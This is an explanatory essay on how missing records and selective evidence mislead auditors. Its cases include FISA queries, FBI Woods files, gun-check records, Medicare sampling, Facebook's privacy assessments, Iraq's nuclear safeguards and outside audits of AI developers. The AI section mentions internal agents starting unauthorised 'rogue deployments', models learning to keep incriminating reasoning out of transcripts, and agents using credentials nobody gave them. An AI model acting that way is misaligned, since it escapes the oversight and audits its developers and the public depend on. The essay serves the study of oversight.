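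The logs had a bigger gap. NSD has no direct access to the FBI's search systems and works from logs that the FBI sends each week. In about August 2024, it learned of a filter in the main system that let users pick out a particular participant's communications. NSD concluded that using the filter was itself a search, but the system had never recorded it as one, so nobody could review or even count those searches. NSD thought most of them would have met the legal standard, because they narrowed a search the user had already made. But searches for Americans made this way probably lacked the required approval, justification and record. The FBI turned the filter off in early 2025 and later restored it with logging. The 98.6% compliance rate therefore covers only logged searches that staff labelled as American, including any foreign ones labelled that way by mistake.

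The Inspector General relied on NSD's legal judgments and did not examine individual queries. The report concludes that the widespread violations of earlier years appear to have stopped, but that one year is too short to show that the problems are over.

### Withholding records for secrecy

The filters came up again in 2026, in a ruling that the public can't read. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the surveillance court objected in a 17 March opinion to filters that gave analysts access to Americans' communications without the approvals, justifications and records the law requires. The court still authorised another year of collection. The Justice Department reportedly appealed. In October, two senators complained that the government had missed the 13 September legal deadline for publishing the opinion or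 a summary.

The government has continued to publish a compliance rate, which its fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* puts at 98.9%. The small print limits this figure to queries that the FBI identified and NSD reviewed. IBTimes UK dates a fact sheet with this figure to eight days after the ruling. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that both the audits and the annual count missed unlogged filter searches. That criticism is right about any search that left no record, however carefully NSD reviewed the others, but the number of such searches is unknown.

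Secrecy is a good reason to keep an intelligence target's name out of a public report, but a poor reason to publish a favourable rate while withholding a finding about what the rate leaves out. Under the Yellow Book's sensible rule, auditors who omit confidential information from a report should disclose the omission and the circumstances that make it necessary. When a record is secret, someone independent must also see it in full. In this case the court did, but it depends on the government to report violations, and the government can't report searches that its systems never logged.

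The 2024 law's requirement to audit every search was due to end by 20 April 2026, or earlier if the Attorney General certified that the FBI had an internal process for auditing every such search. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, but the March court order allows collection until March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the House passed a renewal in April under which the office of the Director of National Intelligence would review every FBI search for an American each month. The Senate voted 47–52 against taking it up, and Congress was still arguing in November about how to renew the law. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has said that the bureau runs a "continuous double audit" of its queries, but an agency can end a voluntary audit at any time.

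### Gun records destroyed within a day

Licensed gun dealers in the United States must check a buyer against the National Instant Criminal Background Check System before a sale. The FBI runs the checks for many states and logs the results. The Brady Act of 1993, which created the system, requires the FBI to destroy its records of approved sales, but it also requires the Attorney General to ensure the system's privacy and security, which takes some auditing. The Act sets no deadline for destroying the records.

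The Justice Department repeatedly shortened the retention period. It proposed 18 months in June 1998 and later that year set a six-month maximum. The National Rifle Association sued for immediate destruction, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the law allowed temporary retention for audits. The department cut the limit to 90 days in July 2001. Three days after that limit took effect, it proposed destroying the records before the next business day. Congress then required destruction within 24 hours in an appropriations act for 2004. GAO noted this requirement in an update to another report titled *Gun Control* and added that it makes prohibited buyers harder to identify. The 24-hour limit still applied in 2026.

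The privacy case is serious because the records concern people who have done nothing wrong, and a log of approved buyers could become a register of gun owners, which the Brady Act forbids. The Violence Policy Center's *Prompt Destruction of Records of Allowed Transactions*, which opposes the change, notes that the Justice Department relied on the act's privacy and registration provisions. The worry that officials would use the log for other purposes was also realistic. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI wanted to check names against it. Justice Department lawyers allowed this as a form of audit, while acknowledging that the more immediate purpose was to help the investigation.

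GAO's *Gun Control* (2002) examined how destroying background check records the next day would affect audits. The FBI expected to continue all its routine audits, such as checks of whether its examiners had made the right decisions, by doing them hourly or daily instead of monthly or quarterly. This would require ten auditors in addition to the existing nine. To that extent, the privacy argument succeeds, because an agency that can finish an audit in a day does not need to keep the records for 90 days.

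The new rule was a problem for mistakes that nobody could have recognised on the day of approval. In the first six months of the 90-day rule, the FBI approved 235 sales, later found that the buyers were prohibited from having a gun, and used the log to start recovering the weapons. Reversing the approvals took an average of 34 days. Only seven reversals took less than a day, so under the new rule the FBI could not have started the other 228 recoveries. In one case, a court told an examiner that a woman's assault conviction had nothing to do with domestic violence. Three days after approving the sale, the examiner received a police report showing that she had assaulted her husband.

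The department replied that the numbers were tiny, about 240 out of 2.5 million checks, and would fall as states improved their criminal records. It also offered to keep the dealer's identification number for 90 days so the FBI could trace a sale through the dealer's own paperwork. GAO answered that about half of the 228 cases had depended on the buyer's name or other personal details, because the FBI had discovered the problem during a later purchase and used the log to find the earlier one. GAO also acknowledged that most recoveries involved checks the FBI had not finished in time, and the proposal let the FBI keep those records for up to 90 days.

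Destroying the log would also weaken oversight of dealers. Inspectors from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) copied details from a sample of a dealer's sales and had the FBI compare them with the log, to see whether the dealer had submitted a false name or run a check on somebody who wasn't buying a gun. ATF planned to rerun selected checks instead. A rerun would show whether the person in the dealer's files could legally buy a gun, but not whether the dealer had originally entered someone else's name. The department itself had warned in 1999 that shortening the retention period would make random audits less likely to uncover or deter misuse.

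It is unclear how much this mattered in practice. At the five ATF field offices GAO asked, these comparisons had never revealed a dealer misusing the system. Three offices still thought the comparisons were useful, partly as a deterrent, and two did not. The offices were a judgmental sample, since GAO picked the busiest ones in the divisions that carried out the most inspections, as its report explains. Finding no misuse could mean either that dealers were honest or that the comparisons were bad at detecting misuse.

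Deleting records for privacy is therefore defensible if auditors are checking only whether staff followed the procedure with the information they had, but not if evidence of a violation tends to arrive later. A company that deleted its agents' transcripts after a day might still review that day's work. If it discovered a month later that somebody had misused an engineer's key, though, it could not look up which agent had used it.

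### When the sample decides the bill

Contractors for Medicare, the US public health insurer for older and disabled people, audit doctors, hospitals and other providers for claims that Medicare should not have paid. A contractor can review a random sample of a provider's claims, calculate the average overpayment, and project it to all the provider's claims in the period. The provider then owes money even on claims the contractor did not review.

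By law, a contractor may extrapolate only if there is a sustained or high level of payment error, or if educating the provider has failed to correct the errors. Medicare's guidance treats an error rate of 50% or more as high. Small samples also work best when the error rate is high, because a sample of 100 claims then contains plenty of errors from which to estimate an average.

Contractors usually demand the lower limit of a confidence interval instead of the best estimate, so the imprecision of a small sample reduces what the government recovers. Suppose a provider submitted 10,000 claims, and a random sample of 100 shows an average overpayment of $50 with a standard deviation of $100. The best estimate of the total is $500,000. The standard error of the average is $10, so the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval is about $37.20 per claim, and the contractor would demand $372,000.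 With a sample of 400 and the same average and standard deviation, the demand would rise to about $436,000.

In most compliance audits, by contrast, a smaller sample benefits the audited organisation because it is more likely to show no violations, unless the auditor also reports how high the violation rate could still be. Applying Medicare's approach to an AI developer would mean crediting it only with the compliance rate that the sample could support. After 45 transcripts with no violations, that would be 95% at 90% confidence, rather than the 100% observed.

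Providers also have a reason to challenge bad statistics. They can argue that a contractor misjudged individual claims, left claims out of the list it sampled from, or calculated the projection incorrectly. Contractors must keep enough documentation for someone to recreate the sample. Under a 1986 Medicare ruling, a properly drawn sample is presumed valid unless the provider shows otherwise. Courts have generally accepted the method, including the federal appeals court in Washington in *Chaves County Home Health Service v. Sullivan* (1991) and another appeals court in *Maxmed Healthcare v. Price* (2017). A provider can't win just by pointing out that a larger sample would have been more precise.

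An American whose name the FBI searched has no comparable opportunity, because the search is secret and the person usually never learns of it. If NSD's sample misses the violation, nobody with a stake in the result can object.

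## How have missing records and selected evidence misled auditors?

Missing records do the most harm when the auditor doesn't know they are missing. In 2020 the FBI could not produce four of the 29 files its auditors asked for, but the auditors knew about the gap and could work out how much it might matter. An accounting firm gave Facebook's privacy controls a favourable report for a period in which the company learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users. It is unclear whether anybody told the accountants. In Iraq before 1991, nuclear inspectors accounted for all the material under their supervision while a secret weapons programme grew in neighbouring buildings and elsewhere in the country.

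### The FBI's Woods files

To wiretap or secretly search an American under FISA, the FBI needs an order from the surveillance court, which must find probable cause that the person is an agent of a foreign power. Nobody argues the other side, so the court relies on the facts in the FBI's application. The FBI adopted the "Woods procedures" in 2001 after errors in 75 applications. They require the agent on the case to keep a file with documents supporting every factual statement in the application. A supervisor must check the file and sign a form confirming the check.

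In December 2019, the Justice Department's Inspector General reported serious errors in all four applications to monitor one American during the FBI's "Crossfire Hurricane" investigation. The office then began an audit to find out whether such errors were exceptional. The population was the FBI's 3,399 applications concerning Americans from October 2014 to September 2019. Auditors visited eight field offices and chose 29 of the more than 700 applications those offices had submitted. The sample was judgmental, but its mix of counterterrorism and counterintelligence cases roughly matched the population's.

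Horowitz (2020) reported in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* that the FBI could not find four of the 29 files and did not know whether three of those had ever existed. In each of the other 25 applications, the auditors found statements that the file contradicted, did not clearly support or did not support at all. They found an average of about 20 such statements per application, with a range from fewer than five to about 65.

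The auditors looked only in the Woods files. They didn't search the FBI's other records for support, judge whether any error was material, or check whether an application had left out relevant facts. The department then did its own search and told the court about 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications, according to DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021). These errors were statements that were wrong, incomplete or without any support, and 162 of them related to points the auditors had raised. In another 209 instances, the FBI had proper support for the statement, but the agent had not put it in the file.

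The department's main reply was that only four of the 209 errors were material and that none had affected the court's findings of probable cause. The FBI added that its reviewers had flagged 64, or 2.4%, of the about 2,651 factual statements in the first 14 applications. It also said that all 29 applications predated the reforms it had ordered in December 2019.

An error rate of 2.4% per statement can still leave errors in nearly every application, because each application contains so many statements. The department's argument is relevant to whether the surveillance was lawful, but it doesn't support the claim about procedure, since the rule required a document for every statement and the FBI's own standard was that applications be "scrupulously accurate".

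The department was also judging its own errors. In 30 instances, its lawyers found an error where FBI field staff had said there was none. One field office dismissed an omission as "subjective" and immaterial, but the lawyers later classed it as one of the four material errors. In July 2020, the FBI said publicly that the 201 lesser errors known by then included typing mistakes and slightly wrong dates, but didn't mention that 124 of them were of other kinds. The Woods procedures also don't test for omitted facts, which can matter more than wrong ones. The department concluded that it had lacked probable cause for at least two of the four Crossfire Hurricane applications because of misstatements and omissions in them.

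The FBI and the department's lawyers at NSD already reviewed applications for accuracy, but they told field offices beforehand which applications they would review and expected the staff to gather the supporting documents. Such a review can show that support exists now, but not that the agent had it on file when the application went to court. Even with advance notice, reviews of 42 applications from the same eight offices found about 390 problems, or roughly nine per application. Horowitz expected the notice to reduce the count. The Inspector General's audit found 20 per application, which is consistent with that, though almost all the applications were different. NSD has since decided to stop giving notice.

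In March 2020, the FBI's general counsel ordered every field office to locate its Woods files for the more than 7,000 applications since January 2015. That November, the department told the court that the FBI had accounted for all of them. The Inspector General's staff reviewed the field offices' paperwork and found that at least 183 files, including the original four, had been missing, destroyed or incomplete. An FBI official explained that the FBI considered a file accounted for if the office had rebuilt it before the deadline. The department's statement was true in that sense, but it left out the number the court needed to judge how well the FBI had followed the rule.

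The 183 files are about 2.6% of the total, but the FBI failed to produce four of the 29 files (14%) in the auditors' sample. If the true rate were 2.6%, a random sample of 29 would include four or more missing files less than 1% of the time. This doesn't prove that the inventory undercounted, because the sample wasn't random and files may have gone missing mostly in certain offices. But DOJ OIG called its figure a minimum because the offices had reported in hundreds of documents with no common format.

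### What four missing files could hide

An auditor who knows how many records are missing can calculate the lowest and highest possible share of selected records with violations. Suppose the auditor selects n records, receives m of them and finds violations in k. The share is k/n if all the missing records are clean and (k + n − m)/n if they all contain violations.

For the Woods files, n is 29 and both m and k are 25, so the share of sampled applications with problems was between 25/29 and 29/29, or 86% to 100%. If the auditors had found no problems in the 25 files, the range would have been 0% to 14%. The gap between the two limits is always the share of records that are missing, but its importance depends on the result. Even if the four missing files had been clean, 86% of the sample would still have had problems. After 25 clean files, however, the auditors could not have told whether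 the FBI had made no mistakes or had made them in about one application in seven.

The department's later search provides a check on the method. Of the 25 applications that had files, 24 contained errors. Treating the other four as unknown puts the share with errors between 83% and 97%. Three of those four turned out to contain errors too, so the true share was 27 of 29, or 93%.

The calculation also depends on what counts as a violation. If the rule requires a complete Woods file for every application, a missing file is itself a violation, and all 29 applications failed.

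These limits describe only the 29 selected applications. If the sample had been random, the auditors could have projected the result after adding the uncertainty from sampling. If all 29 files were clean, the violation rate would be below 9.8% with 95% confidence. If 25 were clean and the auditors counted the four missing ones as violations, the upper limit would be about 29%.

This is a demanding standard for an AI developer. Suppose the developer in the running example can't produce one of the 299 transcripts that would support its 1% claim. If the auditor counts the missing transcript as a violation, the upper limit rises to 1.58% and the sample no longer supports the claim. The developer could fairly object that disk failures can destroy records. An auditor might accept that, but only with evidence of why this transcript is missing.

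The worst case matters even more for rare violations. Suppose 10,000 of the 10 million transcripts (0.1%) are missing, and they include all 100 violations. An auditor who reads the other 9,990,000 perfectly will find none of them. The auditor can still conclude that at most 0.1% of sessions broke the rule, so the 1% claim still holds. But that limit allows for up to 10,000 violations, and the auditor has no basis for saying there were none.

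### Why records seldom go missing by chance

Auditors can rarely safely assume that records went missing by chance, because the cause of the loss is often connected to what they are looking for. If the loss were random, they could ignore the missing records and treat the rest as a slightly smaller sample.

The FBI required agents to create Woods files but had no rule about where to keep them or for how long. Field offices thought that some files had probably been lost when an agent transferred, and that others had been destroyed after the case closed. Some agents kept a single file for an application and all its renewals, and removed documents when the latest renewal no longer used the statements they supported. FBI staff called this "cannibalising" the file. Removing the documents made the earlier applications harder to check, and an agent may have dropped a statement because it had turned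 out to be wrong.

Missing records can mislead auditors even when nobody has hidden anything. An agent who is careless with files may also be careless with facts, and an agent who never created a file had no collected evidence to check the facts against. Agencies that delete records on a fixed schedule for privacy remove the oldest ones first, and those may date from before a reform. Missing records can also make the audited party look worse than it was. For example, the FBI later found 209 sets of documents that should have been in the Woods files.

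Deliberate concealment is the worst case because whoever hides the records knows which ones are damaging, so auditors can't assume that a small share of missing records is harmless.

### Facebook's privacy controls

A 2012 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order required Facebook to maintain a privacy programme and have an outside assessor report on it every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC as the assessor. The FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process, but William Kovacic, a former commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do this "on the cheap".

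The population in this case was the set of controls that Facebook used to protect personal information over the two years ending on 11 February 2017. PwC (2018) examined an assertion by Facebook's management that these controls were effective, and described its methods as inquiry, observation and inspection. PwC therefore did not rely on management's word alone, but the assessment began with management's claim. The criteria were also specific to Facebook, rather than a common standard that would let a reader compare it with another company.

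PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance of privacy throughout the period. 9to5Mac's *PwC audit gave Facebook's privacy protections a pass* dates the report to 12 April 2017. PwC had used the same form of examination for the two years ending in February 2015.

Less than a year after the 2017 report, the public learned about Cambridge Analytica. The firm had worked with the developer of a Facebook app, and apps could collect data about their users' friends. *FOIA Cases*, by EPIC, a privacy group that obtained the assessments, says the collection affected 87 million people and ran from 2014 to 2016, within both assessment periods. Facebook had found out in late 2015, more than a year before PwC's report. MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 data audit said Facebook's practices were A-OK* (2018) noted that nobody knew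 whether PwC had been told.

If Facebook did not tell PwC, the assessors did not know about the most important incident of the period and had no particular reason to ask about it. If it did tell them, they must have decided that the incident didn't undermine their conclusion. The design of Facebook's controls could explain that decision. The FTC later alleged that Facebook generally did not screen app developers before giving them access to data, and only required them to accept its terms. An assessor who tested whether every developer had accepted the terms could have found that control working perfectly, even though it was a bad control.

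Critics also objected to the design of the controls. Black America Web's *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018) reported that users could restrict the information apps could get about them through their friends, but that the option was buried in the site's settings. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto argued that this did not meet the order's requirements.

Even the FTC had trouble telling what the assessments covered, which the reports should have made clear. In June 2015 it wrote to ask about the scope of the latest one, particularly about companies that Facebook had acquired during the period. Facebook's reply, which became public only years later, described how the assessed processes related to acquisitions (Facebook, 2018), and PwC sent a separate letter about its own approach.

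In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order. Under the new order, the assessor must gather facts, sample and test for itself, and must not rely primarily on management's assertions (FTC, 2019). Facebook may not mislead the assessor and, according to an FTC fact sheet, must give it all relevant privacy information. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor. The privacy programme also expressly covers WhatsApp and Instagram.

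The FTC emphasised the new independent testing, but the new rule on reporting incidents may matter more. Facebook must now document any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users and send the report to both the FTC and the assessor within 30 days of discovering the incident. A sample of controls could easily miss an incident that only a few people in the company know about. The new rule requires Facebook to disclose it, though the assessor still depends on the company to recognise and report it.

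The new assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, said it had not relied primarily on management's assertions, and its first report listed gaps and weaknesses in the programme. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Meta's Bid To Halt FTC Hearing Over Teens' Data* reports that the FTC cited such findings in 2023 when it proposed further restrictions, including a ban on using minors' data for advertising. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, said the FTC alleged that Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, had failed to put an effective privacy programme in place under either order.

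At a November 2024 hearing, Meta told the commissioners that it "vigorously" disputed the factual allegations and that the FTC had no authority to change the order in any case (FTC, 2024). The dispute was still in court in April 2026, when the government opposed Meta's renewed attempt to stop the proceedings (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). So there is no final ruling on whether the weaknesses were as serious as the FTC says, but the new assessment did at least give the regulator specific findings to act on.

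### Declared and undeclared sites in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreed to let the IAEA apply safeguards to all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, so the population to be audited was all of that material. In practice, inspectors saw only the facilities that Iraq declared, and only certain agreed points within them. At the Tuwaitha research centre, they had access to two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. They inspected research reactors twice a year, a frequency that Blix (1991) later called unfortunate in *Statement by IAEA Director General Hans Blix on IAEA Inspections in Iraq*.

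In November 1990, the IAEA announced after an inspection that it could account for all material under safeguards in Iraq, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). The announcement seems to have been right about the material Iraq had declared. Iraq had also declared its large imports of uranium concentrate and did not misuse them.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had separated plutonium and enriched uranium in other buildings at Tuwaitha. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning et al., 2010) describes further plants across the country for converting and enriching uranium and for developing weapons, some not yet operating. Iraq had supplied the programme with more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate that it produced itself. The Washington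 Institute counts 30 sites with nuclear activities. Iraq had declared nuclear material at only one of them.

Iraq changed its account as the inspectors learned more. The dates below come from IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991).

| Date in 1991 | What Iraq declared |
| --- | --- |
| 18 April | Nothing that fell under the Security Council's resolution |
| 27 April | Some nuclear materials and facilities |
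| 7 July | A large secret enrichment programme, days after inspectors had concluded that one existed |
| 27 July | More nuclear materials, confirming a secret effort to separate plutonium |

In the weeks before the July declarations, Iraqi officials refused inspectors entry to two sites and removed equipment. The IAEA's board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement on 18 July.

A declaration is correct if everything in it is accounted for, and complete if nothing is missing from it. The IAEA now defines safeguards as checking both. Iraq's agreement also covered both in principle, but as Rosenthal and colleagues explain, inspectors put nearly all their effort into correctness. The sampling formulas for nuclear inspections can't establish completeness, because even weighing every declared item in Iraq would have revealed nothing about an undeclared plant. The worst-case calculation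 for the Woods files doesn't help either, because it requires knowing how many records are missing.

Checking the declared material was still worthwhile. Iraq later admitted that before the war it had begun a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under safeguards. The IAEA judged that this violation would have been easy to detect.

Iraq was not legally required to declare some of what inspectors didn't know about. It did not have to report a new facility until 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it, so it could almost finish building a plant without telling anyone. It also did not have to report its home-produced concentrate, or factories that made enrichment equipment but handled no nuclear material. An auditor who confirms that an organisation has handed over every record the rules require may still be missing most of what matters.

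The IAEA already had the power to request "special inspections" at other locations, but it had never used this power to look for undeclared sites. Blix said this was because it had never had information suggesting a need to. At least one government suspected the site at Tarmiya before the war. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have followed up without much stronger evidence, even if that government had shared its suspicion.

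### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's board responded in 1992 by requiring countries to report the design of new facilities earlier. In 1997 it approved the Model Additional Protocol. Countries that accept this supplementary agreement must report on much more of their nuclear industry, including research, the manufacture of certain equipment, and exports. Inspectors can enter any building on a declared nuclear site, and they can request access elsewhere if they have a question or find an inconsistency. They can also take environmental samples, such as surface wipes, which can reveal traces of nuclear work.

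According to the IAEA, Iraq could not have hidden most of its activities in the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha if inspectors had had these powers. That is believable, since inspectors were already visiting the site. Finding plants elsewhere is harder because, as Blix told the US Senate, inspectors can't search every inch of a country and must learn from other sources where to look. The Protocol also binds only the countries that accept it. By March 2009, six countries with several nuclear facilities but no nuclear weapons, including Iran and Brazil, had not accepted it.

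Inspectors in North Korea had discovered an incomplete declaration in 1992, even without the Protocol. North Korea declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Plutonium samples and wipes from its equipment indicated several operations, and American satellite images showed two undeclared structures that looked like stores for radioactive waste. The waste would have helped inspectors work out how much plutonium North Korea had produced, but North Korea refused them access. The IAEA could therefore report that the declaration was inconsistent with the evidence, but could not determine how much plutonium it left out.

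## What have AI developers let outside auditors see?

Unlike nuclear inspectors, who get their access from treaties, outsiders who examine frontier AI developers have so far worked mostly under contracts that the developers negotiated and could have refused. Many of these contracts have been with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Since 2025, METR's access has grown from reading a company's report and asking questions to having laptops and office space inside the company, though its freedom to publish has grown less steadily.

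Outside scrutiny used to focus on testing models. As late as November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* described third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add to the evidence for safety claims. Most of the engagements below also cover how a company trains, monitors or uses its models internally. The terms given here for OpenAI's November 2026 agreements come mostly from announcements quoted in the newsletter thezvi.

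| Engagement | People and time | Access | Exclusions and limits | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR reviews Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025 | Small team, about ten weeks | Unredacted report, internal review, sample data, written answers, one staff interview | METR could not verify computing figures | Anthropic reviewed the text and changed nothing |
| METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, 2026 | One-month assessment window | Best internal models, answers about internal use and monitoring | No clear standard for what companies had to share | No veto, but companies could redact their own information or leave silently |
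| METR and Redwood Research test OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | Two researchers, three weeks | Internal code, documentation, some technical staff | Escorts on site, OpenAI devices only | Broad summary, with no right to disclose redactions |
| METR studies the pace of research at Anthropic, 2026 | About 11 weeks | Internal metrics and documents, about 15 interviews | Particularly sensitive topics | Anthropic could redact anything |
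| METR embedded at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six staff | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Six staff, four months | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour, approved staff | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say |
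| METR at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | First phase covers one training run | Versions of the model, training records, monitoring records | Other training runs | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Six weeks | Alignment tests and results, selected models | Anything OpenAI has not approved in advance | Nothing public on internal-only models |
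| Goodfire at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | A team of interpretability researchers | Internal workings of models, including during training | Not spelled out | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

### Reviewing the company's own argument

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic asked METR to review the argument before publication. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how a small team read the unredacted report and questioned Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

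METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions its assessment depended on and asked the company to confirm each one. One was that Anthropic had withheld nothing that researchers would consider essential for judging the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities. This is an attestation of completeness, much like the written statement that accountants collect, and it has the same weakness. METR did ask Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, which gave anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object.

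At least one answer was doubtful. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters to an auditor because it can teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its transcripts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing here suggests bad faith. But METR asked for more detail in only five areas, chosen because they seemed important, so the result cannot be generalized to the answers it did not pursue.

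METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had conducted one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. If a tenth of the relevant staff knew that an answer was wrong, one interview with a randomly chosen employee would have a 10% chance of reaching one of them, and a 95% chance would take 29 interviews. These figures assume random selection, which an open call for volunteers doesn't provide.

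METR had to accept some other answers in good faith. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used for successive models, and it relied on the company's statement that no whistleblower had reported a relevant breach of its safety policy. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but acknowledged that its methods would not have been robust against a developer trying to game the review. It could judge whether Anthropic's argument followed from the evidence supplied, but not whether that evidence was complete. It recommended that Anthropic put more effort into documenting incidents, since how convincing a report of no concerning incidents is depends on how thoroughly the company looked for them.

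The redactions worked fairly well. METR saw the report with and without them, so it could tell the public that Anthropic had marked them accurately, that they were justified on balance, and which ones mattered to its conclusions. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication but made no changes.

Later reviews followed a similar pattern. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, again with nonpublic evidence. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report as a result. An auditor working on these terms can therefore publicly reject a company's argument, but it can't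 say how often the company's agents used credentials that nobody gave them, because that would require examining the agents' transcripts.

### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The companies also supplied nonpublic information about how they used and monitored AI internally, partly through a questionnaire. METR did not tie the exercise to any product release.

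A "rogue deployment" is a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust. This conclusion does not address whether any agents actually started one.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They received a draft a week before publication. But they could redact or anonymise any nonpublic information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

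A company could also leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. There is no sign that any did, but if a fifth company had joined, disliked METR's private report on it and withdrawn, readers would have seen the same four names. This makes it unsafe to treat the four as typical of the industry, even setting aside that they volunteered.

METR was unusually open about how its dependence on good relations with the companies puts pressure on its judgment. It wrote that this dependence led it to offer the silent exit and to set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any auditor should drop claims it can't defend, but one that needs to be invited back may become too quick to decide that a claim is indefensible.

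The new right to publish without approval did not extend to other work. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post. METR said this was because it had received sensitive information. That is a better reason for lawyers or security staff to review the post than for a communications team to do so.

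### Evidence that only the auditor has seen

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to test how well the company monitored its internal agents. CNA reported that the two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and the devices it issued to them never left the premises.

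OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers had no right to independently disclose that it had done so. That restriction is harder to defend than the redactions, because readers can't tell whether a summary is just short or is missing something important. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

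From mid-August to late October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it considered figures as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times plausible. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

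METR's access to Anthropic was deep but had gaps. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list: internal benchmark scores, computing figures, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also knew the unreleased models only by codenames that differed from Anthropic's internal ones. This did not matter much for a study of overall progress, but an auditor matching models to transcripts or access logs would need the internal names or a key to the codenames.

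Information withheld from the auditor is a scope limitation, whereas a redaction affects only the reader. METR's conclusion may be just as sound as if it had published everything, but outsiders can't check it and have to trust METR's competence and independence. METR said that the public had to rely on its judgment more than it considered ideal. It was free to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and that some of METR's key findings depended on that evidence.

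Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. This is a strong argument for hiding research methods, but it wouldn't justify hiding how many agents had broken a company rule, since a count of violations doesn't help anyone build a better model.

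### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, which means having them work inside a developer's offices or systems for a period. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its risk assessment teams, CNA reported. This is employee-level access, comparable to what an employee doing similar work would have. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

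Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions the evaluator can challenge publicly |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

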